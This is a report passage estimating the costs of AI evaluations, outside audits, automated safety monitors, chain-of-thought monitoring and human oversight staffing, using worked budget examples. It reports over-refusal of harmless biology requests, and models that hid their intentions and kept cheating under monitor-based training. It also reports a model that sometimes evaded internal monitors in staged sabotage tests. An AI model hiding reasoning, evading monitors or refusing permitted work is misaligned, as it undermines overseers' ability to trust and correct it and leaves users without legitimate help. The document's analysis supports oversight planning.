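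Computing has the clearest public prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, by multiplying the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model read and wrote by the lowest price found. A run of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost a median of eight cents among models that had at some point offered the best value. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, cost thousands of dollars to run with some models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At $3,000 an attempt, the computing in the table would cost $2.4 million, more than six times as much as all the other parts together.

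Gundlach and colleagues give the price of a single run, but one run is rarely enough because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Epoch AI, the research group that recorded the tokens, ran many models 8 to 16 times on a benchmark. Halving the random error in a score takes four times as many attempts. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test whole systems or groups of agents instead of a single model. Agents therefore need more attempts, and each attempt tends to take longer.

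The cost of the parts that need people depends mostly on how long those people work. If the tasks in the table took a person 16 hours instead of four, the baseline would cost $480,000, more than the whole evaluation costs now. Similarly, at the €200 an hour that Renda and colleagues assumed, a red team of three experts who spent a month trying to get an advanced model to help with a cyberattack would cost about €96,000, compared with €6,000 for the red team in the EU study.

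Laboratory trials can cost even more. To test whether a model helps beginners do dangerous biology, researchers compare people who have its help with people who don't. They have to rent a laboratory and pay participants and supervisors for weeks. If 40 participants were each paid $1,000 a week for eight weeks (also invented figures), their pay alone would come to $320,000.

A developer may also have to pay for several rounds of testing before release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle to NPR in which developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Two extra rounds would raise the first bill in the table from $400,000 to $520,000.

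### What an outside audit costs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to look beyond a model's test scores and examine the developer as a whole, including its unreleased models, security and decision-making. They propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can find | What they may miss | Rough price |
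|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Parts of the system's internals, training logs, incident records, staff from many departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
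| 3, high | Several years | All models and all relevant decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, tampering with the auditors' own tools | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

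Brundage and colleagues rightly call these prices loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". The second level's price has no upper limit. The third and fourth levels have the same price, although the fourth adds hardware checks and several independent teams and should surely cost more. When they published the estimates in January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, so nobody could have checked either price against an actual audit.

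Staff time gives a rough check on the price range for level 1, the lowest level. A team of six working on an audit for four months would do 24 person-months of work, or two FTE-years. At $300,000 per FTE-year, including overheads, the team would cost $600,000 before compute costs. The team and the cost per FTE-year are both assumptions, so the estimate shows only that a price in the level 1 range could pay for a small team for a few months.

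The auditor's fee also excludes the developer's own costs of being audited. The developer's staff have to sit for interviews, find documents and build a secure place for the auditors to work. Brundage and colleagues expect the higher levels to take more of both the developer's and the auditor's time, but don't estimate the cost.

A lifetime cost estimate depends as much on the number of audits as on their price. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They would check slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and let each release, major training run or serious incident trigger a further review. Automated checks would cover whatever changes fastest.

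For a developer with three releases a year, a level 1 audit of each release would cost $4.5 million to $9 million over five years. One level 2 audit a year would cost $5 million or more over the same period. The developer could therefore spend as much on the shallower level 1 audits and learn less about the company as a whole, though it would learn about each release sooner.

These prices are for companies that build the most advanced models. An insurer with one claims agent should pay less. The worked example uses $150,000 a year, half the price of the cheapest audit here, but that figure is invented. Replacing it with the level 1 range would add $750,000 to $2.25 million to the five-year total.

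### Why a budget is not a price

Governments test models too. According to an opinion piece in Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its US counterpart gets $10 million. Dividing a budget by the number of models tested gives only a crude cost per model. If the British institute tested 30 models a year, which is another invented number, the result would be £2.2 million per model.

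That would be a poor estimate of what one more evaluation costs. An institute like this also pays for research and for tests it hasn't used yet. Even if it only evaluated models, the average would mislead, because the first evaluation with a new set of tasks costs much more than the next. A team that used the tasks in the table above on ten models would spend $940,000, or $94,000 per model, but an eleventh model would add only $60,000. The smaller American budget also doesn't show that the US tests models more cheaply, since the US may test fewer of them or test them less thoroughly.

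A budget can also understate cost. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, accepts no payment from the companies it works with but does receive access and tokens from them. The developers bear the cost of those tokens, which may not appear in METR's accounts.

Announcements of new funding need even more care. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Commitments can cover several years, so METR isn't necessarily spending five times as much as before. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Together, that would pay for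 2,000 audits at $1 million each, far more than there are advanced developers to audit. Most of the money must therefore be meant for something else, so a forecaster can't use the total to estimate what an evaluation costs.

### Two opposite trends in computing prices

Anyone who forecasts computing costs has to choose between two opposing trends. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

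Computing can get cheaper while the best score gets more expensive, because the best models do much more computing for each answer. For example, if a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

Suppose a team runs a set of tests once a year and pays $10,000 for computing in the first year. The two trends lead to very different five-year totals:

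| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same performance, 10 times cheaper a year | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 | $11,111 |
| Same performance, 5 times cheaper a year | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 | $80 | $16 | $12,496 |
| No change in price | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Best model, 3 times dearer a year | $10,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $270,000 | $810,000 | $1.21 million |
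| Best model, 18 times dearer a year | $10,000 | $180,000 | $3.24 million | $58.3 million | $1.05 billion | $1.11 billion |

Evaluators would use fewer tasks or fewer attempts long before one set of tests cost a billion dollars. The last row shows the danger of extending 19 months of data over five years. A developer that always tests its newest model could instead assume that the cost triples for two years and then holds steady, which gives $310,000. That is also a guess, but it doesn't depend on the trend lasting longer than anyone has observed it.

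The falling price trend applies to a deployer whose needs stay the same, such as the insurer with its claims agent. But the insurer has to switch to a newer, cheaper model to get the lower price, since Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of an owner changing a proprietary model's price. In the worked example, every switch requires a $60,000 re-evaluation. If computing for the tests costs only $20,000 each time, cheaper computing alone can't cover the cost of switching.

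The size of the fall is also less certain than "5 to 10 times" suggests. The estimated yearly factors are 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond, 11.7 for a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified. The last estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 0.68 to 32, so the data are consistent with a price that rose by nearly half each year. All three estimates cover only models that offered the best value when they were released. Across all models, the factors are 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. A company that chooses its model for speed, or because it already has a contract, will probably save less.

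Prices also fell more slowly for easy tasks than for hard ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of achieving a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The slower rate may be the better guide for a simple agent.

### How long a set of tests lasts

A test suite loses value as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 14 months after the release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the tests can no longer show which is better, or how much better the next one is.

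METR's tests have a related problem. METR measures a model's ability by how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable results above 16 hours, a level the strongest models have reached. The same tasks still work for weaker models, which many companies use.

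The lifetime of a suite can matter more to a budget than its price. If a $1 million suite lasts five years, it costs $200,000 a year. If it lasts 14 months, it costs about $857,000 a year:

$1,000,000 × 12 ÷ 14 ≈ $857,000

The difference in cash is a little larger. If each suite lasts 14 months, a developer that needs a working suite for five years has to buy replacements after 14, 28, 42 and 56 months. It pays $5 million for five suites, instead of $1 million for one that lasts the full five years. With three releases a year, the suite costs about $67,000 per release if it lasts five years and $286,000 if it lasts 14 months.

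Even this may be too low, because it assumes that each replacement costs the same as the original. A harder suite needs longer tasks, which make the human baseline more expensive, as in the earlier example where it rose from $120,000 to $480,000. An old suite usually has some remaining value, though. Its owner can use it on cheaper models, or to check that an update hasn't made a model worse, and should subtract that value from the cost of replacement.

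Some safety tests also stay useful for much longer. If a test checks whether a claims agent ever pays out money without approval, the operator wants a perfect score. The test remains useful even after every model passes it, as long as nobody has trained the models on the answers. An estimator should therefore assume a short lifetime for tests of ability and a longer one for tests of required behaviour.

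### Who pays

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise. These embedded evaluators would have about the same access as employees, but both promises left open who would pay for them.

Outside evaluations of Anthropic have so far been funded in at least two ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it wants the money to come from a shared fund or from governments in the long run. METR uses its own money. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people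 and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. If he is right, the cost of this first phase would be a poor estimate of the cost of the promised access.

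An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from the company it was auditing. They worry most about small assessors, which can come to rely on a single client. A firm as large as Accenture can more easily withstand losing a client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have other business with developers that it wants to keep. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers and take no payment that depends on their findings.

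The estimated cost of an audit depends on who paid for it and whose costs are being counted. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. In length and access, it resembles a level 2 audit, which might cost $1 million or more. Anthropic paid no fee, so its estimate would include only the tokens, the workspace and its employees' time. A state estimating the cost to society would also have to count METR's work, which donors paid for.

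Free assessments are also a risky basis for a five-year forecast. If donors lose interest, the developer will have to pay for the assessments or go without them. If governments set up the shared fund that Anthropic wants, developers may have to contribute whether or not anyone audits them that year. Brundage and colleagues would make outside funding a condition of their third level of assurance, so a developer couldn't reach that level by paying for the audit itself.

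Most of this spending is still voluntary, but that is starting to change. California's governor has signed a law that creates a framework for independent verification organisations and another that sets up a state register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two US House members introduced in July 2026, also provides for independent verification organisations. Under the policy nonprofit Fathom's model, the government would license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria.

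Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, so a five-year estimate from 2027 to 2031 should include four of them for a developer that has to comply. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, the four would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million at level 1, or at least $4 million at level 2. If the developer would have bought audits of the same kind anyway, most of that cost is not due to the law.

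## Controlled measurements of what automated monitoring costs

An outside audit might happen once a year, but an automated monitor checks every case, so even a tiny cost per case adds up. Researchers can measure this cost directly by sending the same traffic through a system with and without the monitor and comparing the results.

### What to compare

A full comparison covers computing, delay, refusals and task success:

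Added computing = (computing with the monitor − computing without it) ÷ computing without it

Added delay = average response time with the monitor − average response time without it

Added refusals = refusal rate on harmless requests with the monitor − the same rate without it

Lost task success = success rate without the monitor − success rate with it

Because added computing is a percentage of what the guarded model uses, it doesn't transfer well between systems. A monitor that costs one cent a case adds 1% to an agent that spends $1 on each case, but 20% to an agent that spends five cents. Money per case is more useful in a budget. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, estimates the price of each item from the number of tokens going in and out, then takes the average:

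Mean cost = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ N

An estimator should divide the total cost by the number of usable answers instead. In early tests for the same benchmark, GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90% of items, often returning nothing. If a monitor costs one cent per item and answers one item in ten, each usable answer costs ten cents.

An average can also hide long delays on a small share of requests. If 5% of requests wait ten seconds for a second check and the rest don't wait, the average delay is half a second, which no user experiences.

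Running several monitors together can reduce a model's usefulness by less than the sum of their separate effects. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), three filters on a model's input reduced its usefulness by 0.8%, 8.9% and 9.6% when tested one at a time, a total of 19.3%. Together they reduced it by 12.1%, presumably because they block many of the same requests. An operator should therefore test the combination it plans to use.

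### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published measurements for two generations of monitors called Constitutional Classifiers. These AI models block requests and answers about subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the model's input and another on its output. Together the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The team calculated the 23.7% by applying estimated prices per token to a random sample of real queries.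 They assumed efficient software, so an operator with less efficient software would pay more.

The refusal rate also depends partly on the score above which the team sets the classifier to block an exchange. The team picked the thresholds that caught the most forbidden requests while keeping false alarms on public test conversations under preset limits. The rate also depends on the constitution. The 0.38-point figure is for a constitution about chemical weapons. With a different constitution, the same method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% on real traffic, more than four times as high.

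Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began the next generation by making the monitor more expensive. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question, which raised the monitor's computing by half. Then they added a cheap first check, so that the expensive classifier only had to read suspicious exchanges. The cost of this arrangement, known as a cascade, is:

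Cost per exchange = cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

The first check cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second check on everything. The first check made up about 77% of that cost, so it was the obvious place to save more.

The team replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already calculates as it writes. For one mid-sized model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model, so the first check adds almost no computation. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which cut the cascade's cost from 0.43 to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold reduction the team reported.

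| Design | Monitor's computing (first design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Computing fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third designs. The cascade accounts for only a factor of about 1.8, and a newer classifier with better-optimised software accounts for the other factor of three.

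Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computing. This roughly matches the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. But according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, the 1% estimate is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add about 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. They also compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a fall of 87%, but this comparison is less fair. The earlier figure was an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the new one is the share of queries flagged during a month of traffic. The final design also refuses more than the cascade before it, which had a rate of 0.036%. *Exstill* argues that nearly every saving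 in the design of a monitor brings a loss elsewhere, and this may be an example.

### Paying for readable reasoning

Some monitors read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. They work only if that text shows what the model is doing. OpenAI's researchers call what developers give up to keep the text readable a "monitorability tax".

*CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfied a monitor could improve the model, but only up to a point. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating and hid its intentions. A developer that wants readable reasoning may therefore have to give up strong training on the reasoning itself and any gains it would bring.

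OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a more direct cost: the extra computing used when a company replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable, and its reasoning can be easier to monitor. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both this extra computing and a small loss of ability, and gives no single figure for either.

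An operator could calculate the tax for its own system. If the claims agent in the worked example spent five cents on computing per case, and a smaller model with longer reasoning spent eight (both prices are invented), the tax would be $30,000 a year, three times the cost of the monitor. The operator would also have to check that the smaller model handles claims equally well, because OpenAI tested ability only on mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI also trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the results, and it did not compare waiting times.

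It may be cheaper to ask the model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies. This made monitoring more accurate in OpenAI's early tests, and the operator pays for it only when a case needs further checking.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this came "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads the chain of thought, the actions and the rest of the conversation. A similar system covers all work with tools inside the company and alerts people who can stop the work.

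"Significant" could mean very different amounts, depending on the monitor's price. Suppose an agent reads 40,000 tokens and writes 10,000, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. A monitor that reads all 50,000 tokens and writes a 500-token verdict would add 58% to the bill if it cost as much per token as the agent, and about 6% if it cost a tenth as much.

The monitor runs alongside the agent, so customers should rarely have to wait for it. But the agent can do harm before the monitor stops it. An operator that wanted a check before every action would have to accept a delay.

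The insurer in the worked example couldn't easily build such a monitor itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning, not the full text. The insurer therefore has to rely on OpenAI's monitor, which it probably pays for through the price of the model. The insurer shouldn't count that cost again in its estimate.

### False alarms cost more than computing

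In the worked example, the monitor costs $10,000 a year, and each percentage point of flag rate adds $60,000 of human review. A monitor that cost twice as much would pay for itself if it lowered the flag rate by 0.17 points.

Most of that review time probably goes to harmless cases. The flag rate depends on how common dangerous cases are:

Flag rate = share dangerous × detection rate + share harmless × false alarm rate

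Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million cases, it flags 990 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers spend 91% of their time on false alarms, which costs almost $60,000 a year.

This monitor would be excellent by the usual tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone. The monitor above would score 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, while random guessing would score 0.25. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are. That makes it good for comparing models, but the reviewers' workload does depend on how common bad cases are, so the score alone isn't enough to set a budget.

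Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic. At that rate, it would flag 55,000 of the claims agent's cases as suspicious each year, and having people review them all would cost $330,000. A second automatic check can therefore save much more in wages than it costs in computing.

OpenAI's internal monitor flagged its staff's coding agents at a far lower rate. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rate was no more than 0.005%. At that rate, the claims agent would produce 50 alerts a year, and reviewing them at six minutes each would cost $300. But a serious alert can take much longer to review. If each one took two working days, reviewing all 50 would cost $48,000.

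A monitor that blocks cases automatically needs no reviewers, but the operator loses the harmless cases it blocks. At the $2 a case assumed earlier, refusing an extra 0.38% of cases costs the insurer $7,600 a year, and refusing 0.05% costs $1,000. If the agent's computing costs $50,000 a year, cutting the monitor's computing from 23.7% of that amount to 1% saves another $11,350. Even on Anthropic's most favorable figures, the improvement between the two generations would save the insurer about $18,000 a year, as much as lowering the flag rate for human review by 0.3 percentage points.

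### What the comparison leaves out

A refusal rate from general traffic can be far too low for specialists. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models biological sequences to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. These figures don't separate the models' own refusals from blocks by classifiers, and few customers send such material. But a biology company that budgeted for the general rate of 0.05% could underestimate its refusals by a factor of several hundred.

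Results for Astra also differ between testers. OpenAI found that, in general, it was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. But SecureBio, an outside tester, found that with its safeguards active, the model refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

Comparing a system with and without a finished monitor also doesn't measure what the monitor cost to build. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's final design, which would cost $173,600 at $100 an hour. OpenAI used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) in one part of its automated testing of Astra's safeguards, counting only the computing of the model under test. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $400,000. A developer can spread such sums over billions of requests, but an insurer that built its own monitor would have to spread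 them over 5 million cases.

Retraining adds to the cost of monitoring. OpenAI trains its probe-like classifiers separately for each model, because each model's internal numbers follow different patterns. If the insurer had to retrain for three model updates a year at $20,000 each, also an invented price, it would spend $60,000 a year to keep a $10,000 monitor working. A separate classifier that reads only text might need less retraining and be cheaper overall, even though it uses more computing. Both kinds need new examples and thresholds when people find new ways to misuse the model.

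Keeping records probably costs less. At 200 kilobytes a case, the claims agent would produce 200 gigabytes a year, which costs about $50 a year to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. Controlling who may read the records and deleting them on time costs more because it takes staff. Privacy promises can also make incidents harder to investigate. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some customers' data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation.

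The monitor may also stop working before the system is retired. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to sabotage a task and avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI has seen this mainly in staged tests and considers Astra better behaved overall. But if reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, operators will need another kind of monitor. In the worked example, five years of monitoring costs $50,000, and one $100,000 replacement would raise the total to $150,000.

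## Observed staffing of human oversight in working systems

When a monitor flags a case, somebody has to look at it. The EU study based its figure of €7,764 for human oversight on an assumption about how much work this would take. Driverless-taxi companies, hospitals and software firms already employ people to check AI systems, so their records are better evidence, although some keep their staffing secret and others check less than they appear to.

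### From flagged cases to employees

The number of hours that reviewers need depends on three inputs:

Review hours a year = cases × flag rate × minutes per case ÷ 60

The result for the claims agent in the worked example was 2,000 hours a year. An employee works roughly 1,750 hours a year after holidays and sick leave, so the insurer needs 1.14 full-time equivalents.

This assumes that flagged cases can wait until a reviewer is free. If somebody has to respond within a minute, day or night, the insurer must staff a post for all 8,760 hours of the year, which takes about five employees (8,760 ÷ 1,750). At $60 an hour, the post costs $525,600 a year instead of $120,000. The person on duty is busy only 23% of the time, and each review costs $26 instead of $6. For a small operator, the required response time can affect cost more than the flag rate does.

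Real rotas have close to five people for each post staffed around the clock. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the team that advises Aurora's driverless trucks day and night. Team members work 12-hour shifts, three days in some weeks and four in others, averaging 42 hours a week. Four people would therefore cover the 168 hours in a week if nobody took a holiday, fell ill or went on a course.

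Many agents make several decisions in each case, and any of them might need a person. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the expected cost:

Cost per case = c_A × E[T] + (c_H − c_A) × Σ D(s)G(s)

E[T] is the average number of decisions in a case, c_A is the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, and c_H is the cost of one sent to a person. D(s) is the average number of times a case reaches situation s. G(s) is 1 if the operator's rules send that situation to a person and 0 if they don't. The sum is the average number of decisions per case that go to people.

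Suppose a case involves ten decisions at $0.02 each, and on average 0.3 of them go to a person at $6 (invented figures again). The cost is:

$0.02 × 10 + ($6 − $0.02) × 0.3 ≈ $1.99

People handle 3% of the decisions but account for 90% of the cost. If those decisions are spread randomly across cases, about 26% of cases need a person at least once. An estimator therefore has to know whether a flag rate refers to decisions or to cases.

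The flag rate also depends on how cautious the operator is. Pal and Bhattacharya analysed 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company and counted how often each kind of decision had occurred before. Kinds with fewer than 50 precedents made up 1.7% of decisions, and kinds with fewer than 1,000 made up 12.5%. At the invented prices above, sending every decision with fewer than 50 precedents to a person would cost $1.19 a case, and raising the threshold to 1,000 would increase that to $7.69.

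A stricter rule should also prevent mistakes. Pal and Bhattacharya account for this by adding a penalty for each wrong decision that the agent makes alone. If 1% of the 9.7 decisions it makes alone in the first example were wrong, and the penalty were $10 per wrong decision, each case would cost 97 cents more.

### Driverless taxis

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car needs guidance, it sends a request to an assistant, who answers it and then takes the next request from any car in the fleet.

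The ratio depends heavily on what is counted. If a third of the cars were parked or charging, each assistant on duty would cover 29 active cars. If Waymo needs five employees to fill each post, it and its contractors employ about 350 assistants, or one for every 8.6 cars. The ratio of cars to assistants on duty is useful for planning a control room, but a budget should be based on the total number employed.

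Rides are a better basis for a cost estimate than cars. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride accounts for at most 1.8 minutes of paid staff time. The average ride needs less help than that because assistants spend some of their time waiting.

Wages also affect the cost of oversight. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), only Waymo, out of seven companies, uses remote staff overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines. At hypothetical rates of $40 an hour in the US and $10 in the Philippines, assistance would cost about 74 cents a ride. A law requiring all the staff to be in the US would raise that to $1.18.

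These figures are hard to compare with another company's because remote staff do different jobs. Waymo's figure of 70 includes a team that handles crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing, but excludes mechanics and depot workers. Zoox's remote staff monitor its fleet and answer requests. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Some of Motional's cars still have a person on board to supervise, so the company could have few remote staff and still have a high total cost of oversight.

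Zoox also told the US senator Edward Markey that it makes fewer taxis available when its remote staff are overloaded. This keeps payroll down, but the company loses fares.

The most useful number for a forecaster is how often a car needs help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose it. In a letter to Markey, Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. That is a reasonable objection to using the figure to measure how well the cars drive, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a staffing estimate, because an assistant may already have started work on a request when the car resolves it.

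Without that figure, an outsider can estimate what Waymo's assistance costs today but not what it would cost for a different fleet. A new company with 100 cars would have to staff at least one post at all hours, which takes five employees, so it couldn't simply hire 70 ÷ 30 assistants. Its cars might also need help far more often.

### Hospitals

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford that predict which patients may die within about a year, so that doctors can discuss with those patients what care they want. The audit took 115 person-hours and checked how accurate the predictions were and whether they were worse for some groups of patients.

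At an assumed $100 an hour, this comes to $5,750 per model. A hospital that repeated the audit every year for 30 models would need 1,725 hours, or about one FTE.

To save time, the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next year or two, rather than waiting to see which patients did. Even so, the 115 hours of work were spread over eight to ten months, and a budget that includes only the hours would miss the cost of that delay. The clinicians they surveyed most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to doing such audits routinely.

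The Stanford figure is also a poor guide for a hospital that has never done such an audit. In KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he didn't believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. A small hospital might first have to hire data scientists and connect its record systems, which Stanford did not need to do.

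Models can get worse after an audit. KFF Health News describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that prompts cancer doctors to talk to patients about end-of-life care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found this, said that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed, and that many institutions don't routinely monitor their algorithms. Low spending on monitoring may therefore mean that a hospital isn't doing it, and a forecaster who relied on that figure would budget too little.

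An algorithm's performance can drift because of slow changes in medical practice as well as sudden shocks such as the pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, which is about an algorithm in the US health system for veterans, separates the two causes by measuring the years before 2020 on their own. A budget needs a recurring cost for regular checks on slow drift and a contingent cost for an extra check whenever a shock happens.

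Finding a problem also creates more work. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews a case at UW Health in Wisconsin, which introduced software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. After someone changed a template, the accuracy of the software's documentation for diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed the drop because they were monitoring the system, and then had to redesign the template, train users and change how they introduced new ones. An estimate that covered only the dashboard and the meetings would leave out this extra work.

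Wang and Wang distinguish between the work that staff do, the value of their time and the cash that a hospital spends. Nurses who check AI-written notes during their normal shifts may not add to the hospital's spending, but they have less time for patients. Published studies rarely estimate the cost of such work. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported the cost of introducing the system. *Paying for clinical AI* argues that hospitals should count monitoring and oversight along with the vendor's bill, and reassess the total regularly.

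Work done with AI can take less time than manual work even when people check the output. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians took a median of 9.4 minutes to extract data from a patient's records by hand and 3.6 minutes with AI help. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should consider the 5.8 minutes saved over manual extraction. If it is deciding whether to stop checking the AI's answers, it should instead consider the time spent on oversight, which is most of the 3.6 minutes.

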